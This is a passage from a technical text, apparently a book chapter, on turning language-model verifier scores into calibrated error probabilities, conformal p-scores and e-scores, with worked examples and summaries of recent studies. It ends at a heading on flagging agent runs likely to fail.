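Histogram binning is the most direct way to convert a raw score into a probability of error. The designer sorts the calibration outputs into bins by raw score, calculates the fraction that are wrong in each bin, and uses that fraction as the probability of error for any new output whose score falls in the bin.

Suppose one bin holds 100 answers with a mean raw error probability of 0.05, and 15 of them are wrong. New answers in this bin then get a calibrated score of 0.15. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.24. The interval excludes 0.05, so the raw score was almost certainly too low, but the true rate could still be well above or below 0.15.

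The width of that interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of labeled answers, so getting it down to about ±0.03 takes roughly 540 answers in this bin, or 5,400 for ten such bins. The interval also assumes independent answers, so it would be too narrow if the 100 answers came from a dozen problems. If none of the 100 had been wrong, the reported probability of error would be 0, even though the interval would extend to 0.036. A designer can avoid reporting exactly 0 or 1 by using (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k wrong answers out of n, which gives about 0.01 in this case.

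Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of outputs. Equal counts are usually safer for language model verifiers, because equal-width bins in the middle are almost empty when raw scores bunch near 0 and 1. Both methods lose the ranking inside each bin. For example, answers with raw scores of 0.01 and 0.09 both get 0.15 if they fall in the bin described above.

### Fitting a curve

Platt scaling replaces the separate bins with an S-shaped curve:

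r = 1/(1 + e^(−(aL + b))).

L is the raw log-odds of error. The designer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set, the average of −log r over wrong outputs and −log(1 − r) over right ones. A slope a below 1 pulls extreme scores toward 0.5, and b raises or lowers all of them. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.26, a raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.15 and a raw score of 0.001 becomes 0.024.

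Temperature scaling keeps only the slope, setting b to 0 and a to 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature of 1.7 also changes a score of 0.05 to 0.15, but no temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among preset options, by having it judge three candidate answers to each arithmetic problem as true or false. Jev's scores ranked right candidates above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.985. But many wrong candidates had a truth score above 0.5, and with 0.5 as the cut-off Jev judged all three candidates correctly in only 88 of 200 cases. Temperature scaling would leave those decisions unchanged, while Platt scaling could change them through its intercept, b.

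Isotonic regression assumes only that the error rate never falls as the raw score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error by averaging adjacent values that are out of order. Suppose four groups of equal size, ordered by raw score, have error rates of 0.05, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. The middle two are out of order, so both are replaced by their average, and the fitted values are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.40.

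The label counts below for the three curve-fitting methods are only rules of thumb:

| Method | What the designer fits | Labels needed | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Histogram binning | One error rate per bin | At a 15% error rate, 100 per bin for about ±0.07 | Wide bins lose the ranking; narrow ones give noisy rates |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | A few hundred, with several dozen wrong outputs among them | The true curve has another shape, for example because of a cluster of confident mistakes |
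| Temperature scaling | One divisor | Somewhat fewer than Platt scaling | The raw scores are all too high or all too low |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function | Often 1,000 or more | Small samples give jagged steps and false 0s and 1s; the raw ranking is wrong |

The number of wrong outputs matters as much as the total number labeled. At a 5% error rate, two hundred labeled outputs include only ten wrong ones, which is very few for estimating even a slope.

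Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) compared two of these methods in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Their verifier extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and checks them, mostly by looking them up in databases. Its raw score, which they call a trust score, is the fraction of checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out items, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.111 to 0.060, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.088. This fits the usual advice to prefer Platt scaling when labels are scarce, though one split of this size isn't enough to confirm it. The Brier score improved less, from 0.121 to 0.111. A constant score would have got 0.154, so the raw trust score already had most of the advantage over a constant.

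### Why a guarantee needs repeated score values

Platt scaling may work well on one verifier and badly on the next. A designer might therefore want a distribution-free guarantee, one that holds for every raw score and every population of outputs. Gupta and colleagues prove that neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling can provide this guarantee, even with unlimited calibration data. The guarantee requires the calibrated score to take at most countably many values, and a smooth curve can produce a continuum of them. Their own methods use a finite number of bins.

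When every output has a different score, each score appears at most once in the calibration set, with a single label. Two very different populations can then produce calibration sets that look the same. In one, every output has a 50% chance of being wrong. In the other, half the outputs are certainly wrong and half are certainly right, but they are mixed so finely along the score that no pattern is visible. Any interval for the error rate at a new score has to be valid for both populations, so it has to include 0, 0.5 and 1. Gupta and colleagues' results imply that, for 95% confidence, at least 90% of outputs in such a case need an interval from 0 to 1.

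Binning avoids the problem because many outputs share a score, so their labels can be pooled to estimate an error rate. Gupta and colleagues turn the resulting confidence interval into a calibrated score by reporting its midpoint, which differs from the true error rate by at most half the interval's width if the interval contains that rate. For the bin with 15 wrong answers out of 100, the score is 0.16, which is within 0.075 of the true rate with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires the calibration outputs and the new output to be independent draws from the same population.

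Every score a computer produces technically meets the condition, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers, but this helps little when there are thousands of possible values and few labels for each. A practical compromise is to fit a Platt curve, divide its output into about ten bins, and use fresh labels to estimate the error rate in each bin. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so a Platt-scaled score can still be well calibrated for a particular generator and task, which can be checked on held-out outputs.

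### Calibration within groups

A score can match the average error rate of the outputs it covers without matching the error rate for any one kind of output. Suppose that the 100 answers in the bin above were 50 algebra answers, 2 of them wrong, and 50 geometry answers, 13 of them wrong. The reported 0.15 is correct for the bin as a whole, but the error rate is 0.04 in algebra and 0.26 in geometry.

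When a claim failed the chemistry verifier's check, it was actually wrong in 51% of cases for molecular formulas, 55% for formation energies and 20% for crystal space groups. If a designer pooled the three types and gave every failed check the same probability of error, that probability would be far too high for space groups.

Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within every group on a list that the designer chooses:

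P(W = 1 | R = r, output in G) ≈ r for every group G on the list.

If the groups don't overlap, the designer can calibrate each one separately. If they overlap, as "geometry" and "long answers" do, correcting the scores in one group can miscalibrate another. The usual method is to find the combination of group and score level with the largest gap between average score and actual error rate, shift those scores to close it, and repeat until every remaining gap is small. This process ends because each shift lowers the Brier score on the calibration data by the share of outputs affected times the squared gap, and the Brier score can't fall below 0.

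The number of available labels limits how many groups a designer can include. Twenty groups and ten score levels make 200 combinations, so 100 labels for each would require 20,000 labels if the groups didn't overlap. The guarantee also covers only the listed groups, so a score that is calibrated for geometry answers and for long answers may still be badly miscalibrated for long geometry answers.

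Difficulty is an obvious factor to consider when converting a score into a probability of error. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, so no single correction to the confidence can be right for both benchmarks.

### Declining to give a probability

Sometimes the calibration set contains nothing like the output at hand. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, proposes an estimator that returns no probability in such cases. It looks at three properties of a new output:

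- Similarity, q, is the number of nearest training examples, counted outward until the first failure, that the model classified correctly and that belong to the class it now predicts.
- Distance, d, runs from 1 for an output very close to a training example to 0 for one farther away than anything in the calibration set.
- Magnitude is the ordinary logit z_i for each class i.

These replace the usual conversion of logits into probabilities with

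(2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c).

If the logits are 2 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the usual conversion, softmax, gives "right" a probability of 0.88. Schmaltz's formula gives 0.996 when q = 20 and d = 0.9, and 0.80 when q = 0 and d = 1. When d = 0, it gives 0.5 whatever the logits are.

Further steps lower the estimate when comparable calibration examples are few. One subtracts a margin from a quantile used in the calculation. At the 95% level, the margin is 0.136 for 100 comparable examples and 0.043 for 1,000. The estimator reports a probability only if the adjusted similarity and the probability both pass thresholds set on the calibration data. Otherwise it returns a symbol for "no estimate". The search for thresholds can fail, in which case the designer needs more data, a better model or a lower target.

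Unlike ordinary calibration, Schmaltz's target requires the verdicts on outputs with a probability of at least 0.95 to be right at least 95% of the time within each predicted class and within each true class. The condition on true classes rules out a verifier that calls every answer right with probability 0.95. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that verifier is correct 95% of the time overall but wrong about all 50 wrong answers.

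An estimator that never gives a probability also meets this target, so a designer has to check how many outputs get one. The method also relies on assumptions that a plain bin doesn't need, for example that similarity tracks the amount of comparable data. Schmaltz also assumes equal numbers of each class in the training and calibration data, so a designer would have to correct the probabilities for a generator that is wrong only 20% of the time. Still, "no estimate" is useful to a downstream user if their software doesn't convert it to a zero.

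### Training a model to give calibrated scores

Designers can also reward calibration during training. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads two solutions to a problem, writes out its reasoning, and rates each solution from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). For a rating v, they compute

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

and reward the verifier with log p̂ if the solution is right and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. This is a clamped form of cross-entropy. The clamp keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9, so a rating of 10 for a wrong solution costs 2.30 instead of an infinite amount. A rating of 5 costs 0.69 either way.

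The clamp also changes what the ratings mean. The expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the true chance that the solution is right. If that chance is 0.8, the best rating is 8.75, and if it is 0.9 or more, the best rating is 10. Dividing the rating by ten therefore gives overconfident probabilities near the top of the scale, even if training has worked perfectly. The rejection score for a rating v is 1 − p̂, or 0.9 − 0.08v, which can't go below 0.1. Telling a 10% risk from a 1% risk would require a separate calibration set, and would work only if the ratings still differ between the two.

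Garg and colleagues report that training widened the gap between the ratings of right and wrong solutions to competition problems and made the ratings less variable. The wider gap is good evidence of better discrimination, but it doesn't show that the ratings are calibrated.

A Brier-type reward can train the generator to score itself. In RLCR, a model that gives an answer and states a confidence c receives

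z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by being accurate and by stating its confidence honestly.

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model tries. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses and were nearly always confident even when wrong. RLCR mostly shifted their confidence among a few high values. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage called CalibSFT before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and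 the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses at each target value, so that it learned to use the whole scale.

These are the results for the model Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks like its training data and eight benchmarks of other kinds:

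| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | Brier, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.232 |

Rewarding calibration clearly helps, and the better starting point helps further, but the results on other tasks are still poor. The model was correct about 45% of the time on those tasks, so always stating 45% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.25. The full method did only slightly better than this baseline, and RLCR alone did worse. Such training can improve the raw score, but the designer still needs labelled outputs from the task where the score will be used.

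### Verifiers compared with stated confidence

A separate verifier is worth building only if it does better than asking the generator how sure it is, which takes little extra compute. In the chemistry study, the verifier's trust score was better calibrated than the generators' stated confidence. Polat and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for the probability that a claim they had just made was correct. On 958 items with both scores, neither of them recalibrated, the ECE was 0.139 for stated confidence and 0.093 for the trust score. The models' mean confidence was 0.87 and their accuracy was 0.83. That gap of 0.04 is much smaller than the ECE of their stated confidence, so the models must have been overconfident about some claims and underconfident about others.

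Asking for the answer and the confidence in the same response raised the mean confidence to 0.91. The ECE was 0.108, but on a different set of 1,191 items, so it isn't clear whether asking this way improved or worsened calibration.

Polat and colleagues used the same databases to decide which claims were correct as the verifier used to check them, which favours the verifier in the comparison. They scored the claims independently of the verifier's verdicts, but checking claims would be harder in a field without such databases. They also recalibrated only the trust score. Platt scaling might have removed much of the error in the stated confidence too, and the choice between the two scores would then depend more on how well each separates right claims from wrong ones.

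## Converting a raw score into a p-score or an e-score

To report a probability of error, a designer has to estimate how often outputs with each score are wrong. A statistical test doesn't need this estimate. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, and the test keeps the rate of one particular kind of mistake within it. This limit holds even for a bad verifier, as long as new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the user will then accept very little or reject very little.

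### Two null hypotheses

A test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the user gives up only when the evidence against it is strong enough. The tolerance limits how often the user gives up the null when it is true. A verifier's designer can choose either of two nulls:

| Null hypothesis | What the user does when the evidence against it is strong | Mistake that the tolerance limits |
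| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is wrong | Accepts the output | Accepting a wrong output (a miss) |
| The output is right | Rejects the output | Rejecting a right output (a false alarm) |

Neither choice of null limits both mistakes. A user can avoid accepting wrong outputs by accepting nothing, or avoid rejecting right outputs by rejecting nothing. A low p-value is evidence that the output is right if the null is "wrong", and evidence that it is wrong if the null is "right", so software that confuses the two nulls will accept the worst outputs.

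*Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) tests each option of an exam question against the null hypothesis that the option is right, and drops those with a p-value at or below the tolerance. On the MMLU benchmark, at a tolerance of 0.1, the method dropped the true answer in 8.8% to 9.1% of questions across seven models, just under the 10% limit. But for the four models where Ye reports how many options survived, it kept an average of 2.0 to 2.9 per question, so more than half of the options kept were wrong.

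Limiting false alarms makes most sense when correct outputs are rare and losing one is a serious loss, as with proofs of open problems. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) cap the share of valid proofs that a verifier rejects, then try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible. The obvious raw score is the number of "reject" verdicts when a language model judges the whole proof 16 times. Their method, OSVerify, instead splits the proof into parts and has the model propose specific errors in each. The model then judges each proposed error 16 times, and the score is the highest number of "substantial error" verdicts for any one proposed error.

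To set the thresholds, Nie and colleagues scored 100 valid proofs from the Putnam mathematics competition. They wanted 90% confidence that at most 5% of valid proofs would score above the threshold, which with 100 proofs means using the 99th smallest score. Under whole-proof voting that score was 16. At least two valid proofs had therefore received 16 "reject" votes out of 16, and since no proof can score higher than that, the verifier could reject nothing. For OSVerify the 99th smallest score was 15, so it could still reject proofs that scored 16. On new problems, using the model gpt-oss-120b, the results were:

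| Target for false alarms | Raw score | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Whole-proof votes | 0 of 58 | 0 of 50 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 45 of 58 | 2 of 50 |
| 10% | Whole-proof votes | 17 of 58 | 1 of 50 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 47 of 58 | 3 of 50 |

Voting rejected no proofs, partly because of the 90% confidence requirement. An ordinary ranking test, which limits false alarms only on average over calibration sets, could reject a proof with all 16 votes against it as long as no more than four of the 100 valid proofs also had 16 votes against them. The 10% threshold implies that at most five valid proofs had 15 or more, so voting might well have rejected some proofs under the weaker guarantee.

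A verifier could also gain by recognising writing style, because the valid test proofs are official solutions and language models wrote the invalid ones. OSVerify still did better than voting on Hard2Verify, where language models wrote all the solutions. It rejected 84.7% of the invalid ones at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 69.2% for voting. But Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for that comparison on the test solutions themselves, which inflates both methods' results.

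A cap on false alarms doesn't determine how many of the proofs that pass will be valid. In the Putnam test, 48 valid and 13 invalid proofs passed at the 5% target. If only 1 candidate in 100 were valid, an expert would read about 24 proofs for each valid one at the same rates, compared with 100 without a verifier.

### The p-score as a rank

The rest of this section mostly takes "wrong" as the null, as Dhillon and colleagues do. Let f be a non-negative number from the verifier that tends to be higher for right responses, such as its estimated probability that the response is right. Each calibration prompt i contributes one number, f*_i, which is the highest f among its wrong responses, or 0 if it has none. One prompt can have several responses, because the method can score the first step of a solution, the first two steps, and so on. The p-score of a new response with value f is

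p-score = (1 + number of prompts with f*_i ≥ f) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration prompts.

Suppose there are nine calibration prompts. On three of them, the highest-scoring wrong responses have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The other six have no wrong response and count as zeros. A new response with a value of 0.9 is higher than all nine, so its p-score is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.10. A new response with a value of 0.6 is lower than one of them, so its p-score is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.20.

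If the prompts are exchangeable, the value of the highest-scoring wrong response to the new prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, apart from ties. With ten values, it ranks in the top two with probability at most 0.20. A p-score of 0.20 or less requires a place in the top two, so this response gets such a p-score with probability at most 0.20. Every other wrong response to the prompt has a value no higher, and so a p-score at least as high. The probability of accepting at least one wrong response to the prompt is therefore also at most 0.20.

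Earlier methods for filtering language model output use this ranking without reporting the score. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) fix a tolerance and remove claims from an answer until the remainder meets it. Dhillon and colleagues show that a response passes such a filter exactly when its p-score is at or below the tolerance.

### The e-score

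An e-score is the reciprocal of an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null is true. Under the null, an e-value can therefore reach 20, which gives an e-score of 0.05, at most 5% of the time. The formula of Dhillon and colleagues is

e-score = (f + Σ f*_i) / ((n + 1) f).

In the example, the calibration values add up to 1.5, so the e-score is (0.9 + 1.5)/(10 × 0.9) = 0.27. Dividing through by f makes it easier to compare with the p-score:

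e-score = (1 + Σ f*_i / f) / (n + 1).

The p-score adds 1 for each calibration value that is at least f and 0 for the others. The e-score adds the ratio f*_i / f for every calibration value f*_i, so values below f also contribute. Each ratio is at least as large as the 1 or 0 that the p-score adds for the same value, so the e-score is never lower than the p-score.

The scale of f also matters for an e-score. Replacing each probability by its odds, p/(1 − p), leaves the ranking and the p-score unchanged. The calibration values become 0.43, 1 and 2.33, the new value becomes 9, and the e-score falls from 0.27 to 0.14. Odds stretch the top of the scale, which helps when a verifier gives its highest probabilities only to right responses but hurts when it sometimes gives a wrong response a probability near 1, because a single calibration value of 0.999 has odds of 999 and would dominate the sum.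 The designer has to choose the scale before seeing the new response.

The proof that this is valid requires only exchangeability. Suppose the new response with f = 0.9 is wrong and is the highest-scoring wrong response to its prompt. Its e-value is ten times its share of the total over all ten prompts, or 10 × 0.9/2.4 = 3.75. Under exchangeability, each of the ten prompts was equally likely to be the new one. The e-value would have been 3.75, 2.92, 2.08 or 1.25 for the four prompts with a wrong response, and 0 for the other six. These ten values add up to 10, so their average is exactly 1.

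The same argument works in general. The shares of the n + 1 prompts add up to 1, or to 0 if every value is 0. Under exchangeability, each share has the same expected value, which is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), so n + 1 times a share has an expected value of at most 1. The argument requires a calibration set that was kept out of the verifier's training, but it doesn't require f to be accurate.

### Whether to count prompts without a wrong response

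Six of the nine calibration prompts had no wrong response, yet including them lowered the p-score. Ranking the new response against only the three wrong cases gives (1 + 0)/(3 + 1) = 0.25 instead of 0.10. Both scores are valid, but 0.10 is calibrated on all the prompts and 0.25 only on those with a wrong response.

The 0.10 concerns the chance, over all prompts, that the generator makes a mistake and the user accepts it. The 0.25 concerns only prompts where the generator makes a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the user accepted 60 of the 200 wrong ones, which is 6% of all answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The score that counts zeros limits the 6% figure, and the score based only on wrong cases limits the 30% figure, which is the miss rate. Neither score limits the selective error of 7.3%.

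Counting the zeros gives lower scores, but it makes the guarantee depend on how often the generator is wrong. If users start asking harder questions and the generator makes twice as many mistakes, the calibration set contains too many zeros and the limit may no longer hold. Ranking against only the wrong cases still works after that change, provided the new wrong responses get values like those of the old ones. This method is safer when the error rate is likely to change, but it needs enough wrong cases in the calibration set. Dhillon and colleagues use the version with zeros in their experiments.

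### Lowering the tolerance afterwards

In an article for ERCIM News, Dhillon, Pandeva and Curth (2026) describe a response for which the user would accept the same steps at any tolerance from 0.01 to 1. A user who had planned on 0.1 will be tempted to switch to 0.01, which keeps the same steps and sounds ten times safer, but with p-scores this switch invalidates the guarantee.

Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts, each with a wrong response, and no ties. The p-score of a new wrong response is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. A user with a maximum tolerance of 0.10 accepts a wrong response 10% of the time, as promised. If the user then lowers the tolerance to match the p-score, they still accept the same responses, so the 10% limit holds. But they can't rely on the lowered tolerance as an error limit, because they declare 0.01 for some of these mistakes, 0.02 for others,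 and so on, while still accepting 10% of wrong responses overall.

Size distortion measures this gap. If α is the tolerance the user ends up with, possibly after seeing the scores, then

size distortion = E[ 1{error at α} / α ],

where 1{error at α} is 1 if the user accepts a wrong response and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance fixed in advance, keeping this at or below 1 is the same as keeping the error probability at or below α. For the user who lowers the tolerance to the p-score, it is

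0.01 × (1/0.01 + 1/0.02 + … + 1/0.10) = 2.93.

Hemerik and Koning (2024) point out in *Choosing alpha post hoc* that scientists have been able to treat their significance level as independent of the data because most fields have one standard level. If a field accepts even two levels, such as 0.05 and 0.005, a researcher can claim the stricter one whenever the result allows it. For an exact p-value, always doing this gives a size distortion of 0.005/0.005 + 0.045/0.05 = 1.9. A verifier's dashboard with a "standard" and a "strict" setting encourages the same behaviour.

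E-scores keep size distortion at or below 1 however the user chooses the tolerance. Distortion is largest when the user picks the smallest tolerance that still lets in a wrong response, which is that response's own score. The worst case is therefore the average of 1/score for that response. For an e-score, 1/score is an e-value, so this average is at most 1. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proves that a score has this property exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value, so a designer who wants this guarantee has to use e-values in some form.

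### What the bound does not promise

Size distortion is an average, so even when it is at most 1, a user who settles on 0.01 after seeing the scores can have more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 200 wrong answers in the earlier example get an e-score of 0.01, and that the other 190 get scores too high for anyone to accept those answers. The average ratio over all 1,000 answers is then 10 × 100/1,000 = 1, so the bound holds. But if 90 right answers also get 0.01, 10% of the answers with that score are wrong.

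The overall error rate can also exceed the average tolerance. For example, a user might set a tolerance of 0.5 on half of all prompts and accept a wrong response to each, and set a tolerance close to 0 on the rest and accept nothing. The size distortion is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, but the error rate is 50% and the average tolerance is only about 25%.

Ramdas and Wang note in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that there are other possible ways to define a valid tolerance chosen afterwards. Dhillon and colleagues also mention these alternatives but say they are not yet well understood. A useless score can also easily have low size distortion. For example, giving every response a score of 1 satisfies the bound, but then no tolerance below 1 accepts any response.

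### Tests on mathematics and on rated responses

Dhillon and colleagues compared the two scores on two datasets. One of them, ProcessBench, contains solutions by 12 open language models to school, competition and olympiad problems, with the first wrong step marked by human experts. They scored every partial solution and counted it as right if it stopped before the first wrong step. They computed f by multiplying the step probabilities from one of two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K or Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B.

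UltraFeedback contains complete responses by 17 language models, and GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on several criteria. In one test, a response counted as right if its ratings for helpfulness and instruction-following were both at least 4. In another, its ratings for honesty and truthfulness both had to be 5. The guarantees concern GPT-4's ratings, so a response that GPT-4 overrates counts as right. The value f came from UltraRM, a reward model published with the dataset.

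For each test they split the data at random into equal calibration and test halves, and averaged the results over 100 splits. They simulated users who start from a maximum tolerance and lower it to the highest score they have accepted. On ProcessBench they also simulated users who accept a fixed fraction of the partial solutions and then take the highest accepted score as their tolerance. Size distortion stayed at about 1 or below with e-scores, but exceeded 1 with p-scores unless the user accepted nothing. With e-scores, the mean error rate was also below or close to the mean tolerance, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. With p-scores, it was above the mean tolerance.

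They also calculated the worst case, in which the user always picks the tolerance that makes size distortion largest:

| Score | Mathematics, Qwen | Mathematics, Math-Shepherd | Helpfulness and instructions | Honesty and truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw probability of error | 1.89 | 1.30 | 2.25 | 5.42 |
| p-score | 7.21 | 7.46 | 9.60 | 7.55 |
| e-score from probabilities | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
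| e-score from odds | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| e-score, three scales averaged | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

The theorem bounds an expected value, so measured values slightly above 1 don't contradict it. The p-scores did worse than the raw probabilities, which have no guarantee, because a few wrong responses always get the lowest ranks and dividing by a tiny p-score gives a very large ratio. More calibration data makes this worse. In the example with 99 calibration prompts, the worst case is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 = 5.19, and with 999 prompts it is 7.49. The high figures in the table don't show that p-scores fail at their intended purpose, which is to limit errors at a tolerance fixed in advance.

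An e-score doesn't help the verifier separate right responses from wrong ones. Dhillon and colleagues plotted precision (the share of accepted responses that are right) against recall (the share of right responses that the user accepts), and the curves for p-scores and e-scores overlapped. This is expected because, for a given calibration set, both scores put responses in the same order, apart from ties. Using a better verifier did help. On ProcessBench, the Qwen model gave higher precision and recall than Math-Shepherd with either score.

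A user accepts fewer responses with e-scores than with p-scores at the same tolerance. In the worked example, a user with a tolerance of 0.20 who uses p-scores accepts any response with a value above 0.5. With e-scores based on odds, the value has to be at least 0.79. With e-scores based on plain probabilities, the user accepts nothing, because even a value of 1 gives an e-score of 0.25. In the experiments, e-scores also couldn't reach the recall of p-scores when the maximum tolerance was 1 or less.

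A p-score is therefore the better choice when the tolerance is written into a program and nobody will change it in response to the scores. An e-score is worth the loss if people will look at the scores before choosing the tolerance. It also takes less computation, because the program needs to store only the sum of the calibration values, 1.5 in the example, instead of comparing each new response with all of them.

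### Averaging e-values

The average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even when they are correlated, because if each has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. A designer who can't decide between scales can therefore use several. Dhillon and colleagues average the e-values from the probability p, from 1/(1 − p) and from the odds. In the worked example these are 3.75, 5.97 and 7.05. Their average is 5.59, which gives a combined e-score of 0.18.

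Averaging the e-values is a cautious way to combine several verifiers. If one verifier gives an e-value of 20 and three others give 0, the average is 5 and the e-score is 0.20, compared with 0.05 from the first verifier alone. Picking the largest e-value after seeing them all isn't allowed, because the largest of several e-values can have an expected value above 1. Multiplying them requires further conditions, which e-processes are designed to meet.

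Averaging p-scores, in contrast, doesn't generally give a valid p-score. Doubling the average makes it valid, but the result is higher than many of the scores averaged.

### Weighting the items of a rubric

A conformal p-value, which comes from ranking a new case against calibration cases, can also serve as a weight. Many verifiers check a response against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as "gives the answer in one line" or "has an empathetic tone", and report the share it meets. This treats an uncertain judgment about tone the same as a reliable one about format. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose giving less weight to the uncertain judgments.

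Their verifier judges each criterion six times, with six wordings of the same question, and the majority decides. The distance between the share of "yes" verdicts and the decided label measures disagreement: 0 for a unanimous vote, and 1/3 for four votes to two. For about 2,000 calibration judgments, they compute the distance between the share of "yes" verdicts and the true label. The weight of a new judgment is

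w = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as the new one) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration judgments. This is a p-value with "the verifier's verdict is right" as the null. It guarantees that the verifier reaches a right verdict and gives it a weight of α or less with probability at most α.

The method has no matching guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. A unanimous vote has a distance of 0 and every calibration distance is at least 0, so the vote's weight is always 1, even when the verifier makes the same mistake under all six wordings. The existing guarantee also covers only a single criterion's weight before the method rescales the weights to add up to 1, so it doesn't carry over to the response's total score.

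Down-weighting contested judgments can move a rejection score in the wrong direction. Suppose a response meets four criteria unanimously and fails the fifth by four votes to two. With equal weights it scores 0.80, which gives a rejection score of 0.20. If the contested judgment gets a weight of 0.1, the response scores 4/4.1 and the rejection score falls to 0.02. That may be sensible if the fifth criterion is tone. If it is "recommends a safe dose", the doubt is a reason for a person to check the response, and the lower rejection score hides that doubt.

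Pan and colleagues tested the weights by having three verifiers pick the better of two responses on five benchmarks. The weights beat equal weighting in all 15 combinations of verifier and benchmark. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.802 on RubricBench and from 0.625 to 0.759 on a hard part of RewardBench 2. Some of the RewardBench 2 gain came from majority voting over the six wordings, which reached 0.682 with equal weights.

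These results concern discrimination, not calibration. The calibration judgments also came from a different dataset than the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues argue that the calibration dataset's broad range of subjects supports exchangeability, but tone, for example, could still be harder to judge in one dataset than in another.

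## Scoring an output while it is still being produced

If a verifier detects at step five that an agent will fail after forty steps, stopping the agent then saves most of the computation. A verifier can also show when a program that a generator keeps revising is good enough to use. Both tasks require a score after every step, and each additional score is another chance for a misleading one. If a correct output has a 5% chance of getting a high rejection score each time it is scored, the chance of at least one misleading score in 20 independent scorings is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

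Successive looks at one output are rarely independent. If the score never changes, twenty looks are no worse than one. The danger comes from looks that each add some fresh risk. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove that if look t has at least a probability c_t of misleading the user, whatever happened at earlier looks, then the chance of at least one misleading score in T looks is at least

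1 − exp(−(c_1 + … + c_T)).

If each check of a partial output carries an independent 1% risk of wrongly rejecting it, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection over 100 checks is about 63%. A designer could divide a total tolerance of 5% among the checks, for example 0.25% for each of 20, but this requires knowing the number of checks in advance, and agents' runs vary in length.

### Evidence that a user can check at every step

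An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. In its simplest form it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and satisfies the following condition when the null is true:

E[E_t | everything up to step t − 1] ≤ E_{t−1}.

The evidence can rise or fall, but on average it doesn't grow. At any single step its value is an e-value, like those used above for finished outputs. Ville's inequality then gives a limit that covers all steps together. If the null is true,

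P(E_t ≥ 1/α at some step t) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many times the user checks it. The same bound applies to a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and leaves if she reaches £20. She can't have more than £1 on average at the end, so her chance of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20.

For example, suppose a verifier marks each step of an agent's run as fine or doubtful. It marks 10% of steps doubtful in runs that succeed and 40% in runs that fail, independently of the other steps. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so each "doubtful" multiplies the evidence against success by 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each "fine" by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a successful run the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, as the definition requires. If the verdicts are doubtful, fine, doubtful, doubtful, the evidence after each step is 4, 2.7, 10.7 and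 42.7, so it passes 20 at the fourth step.

### E-valuator: flagging runs that are likely to fail

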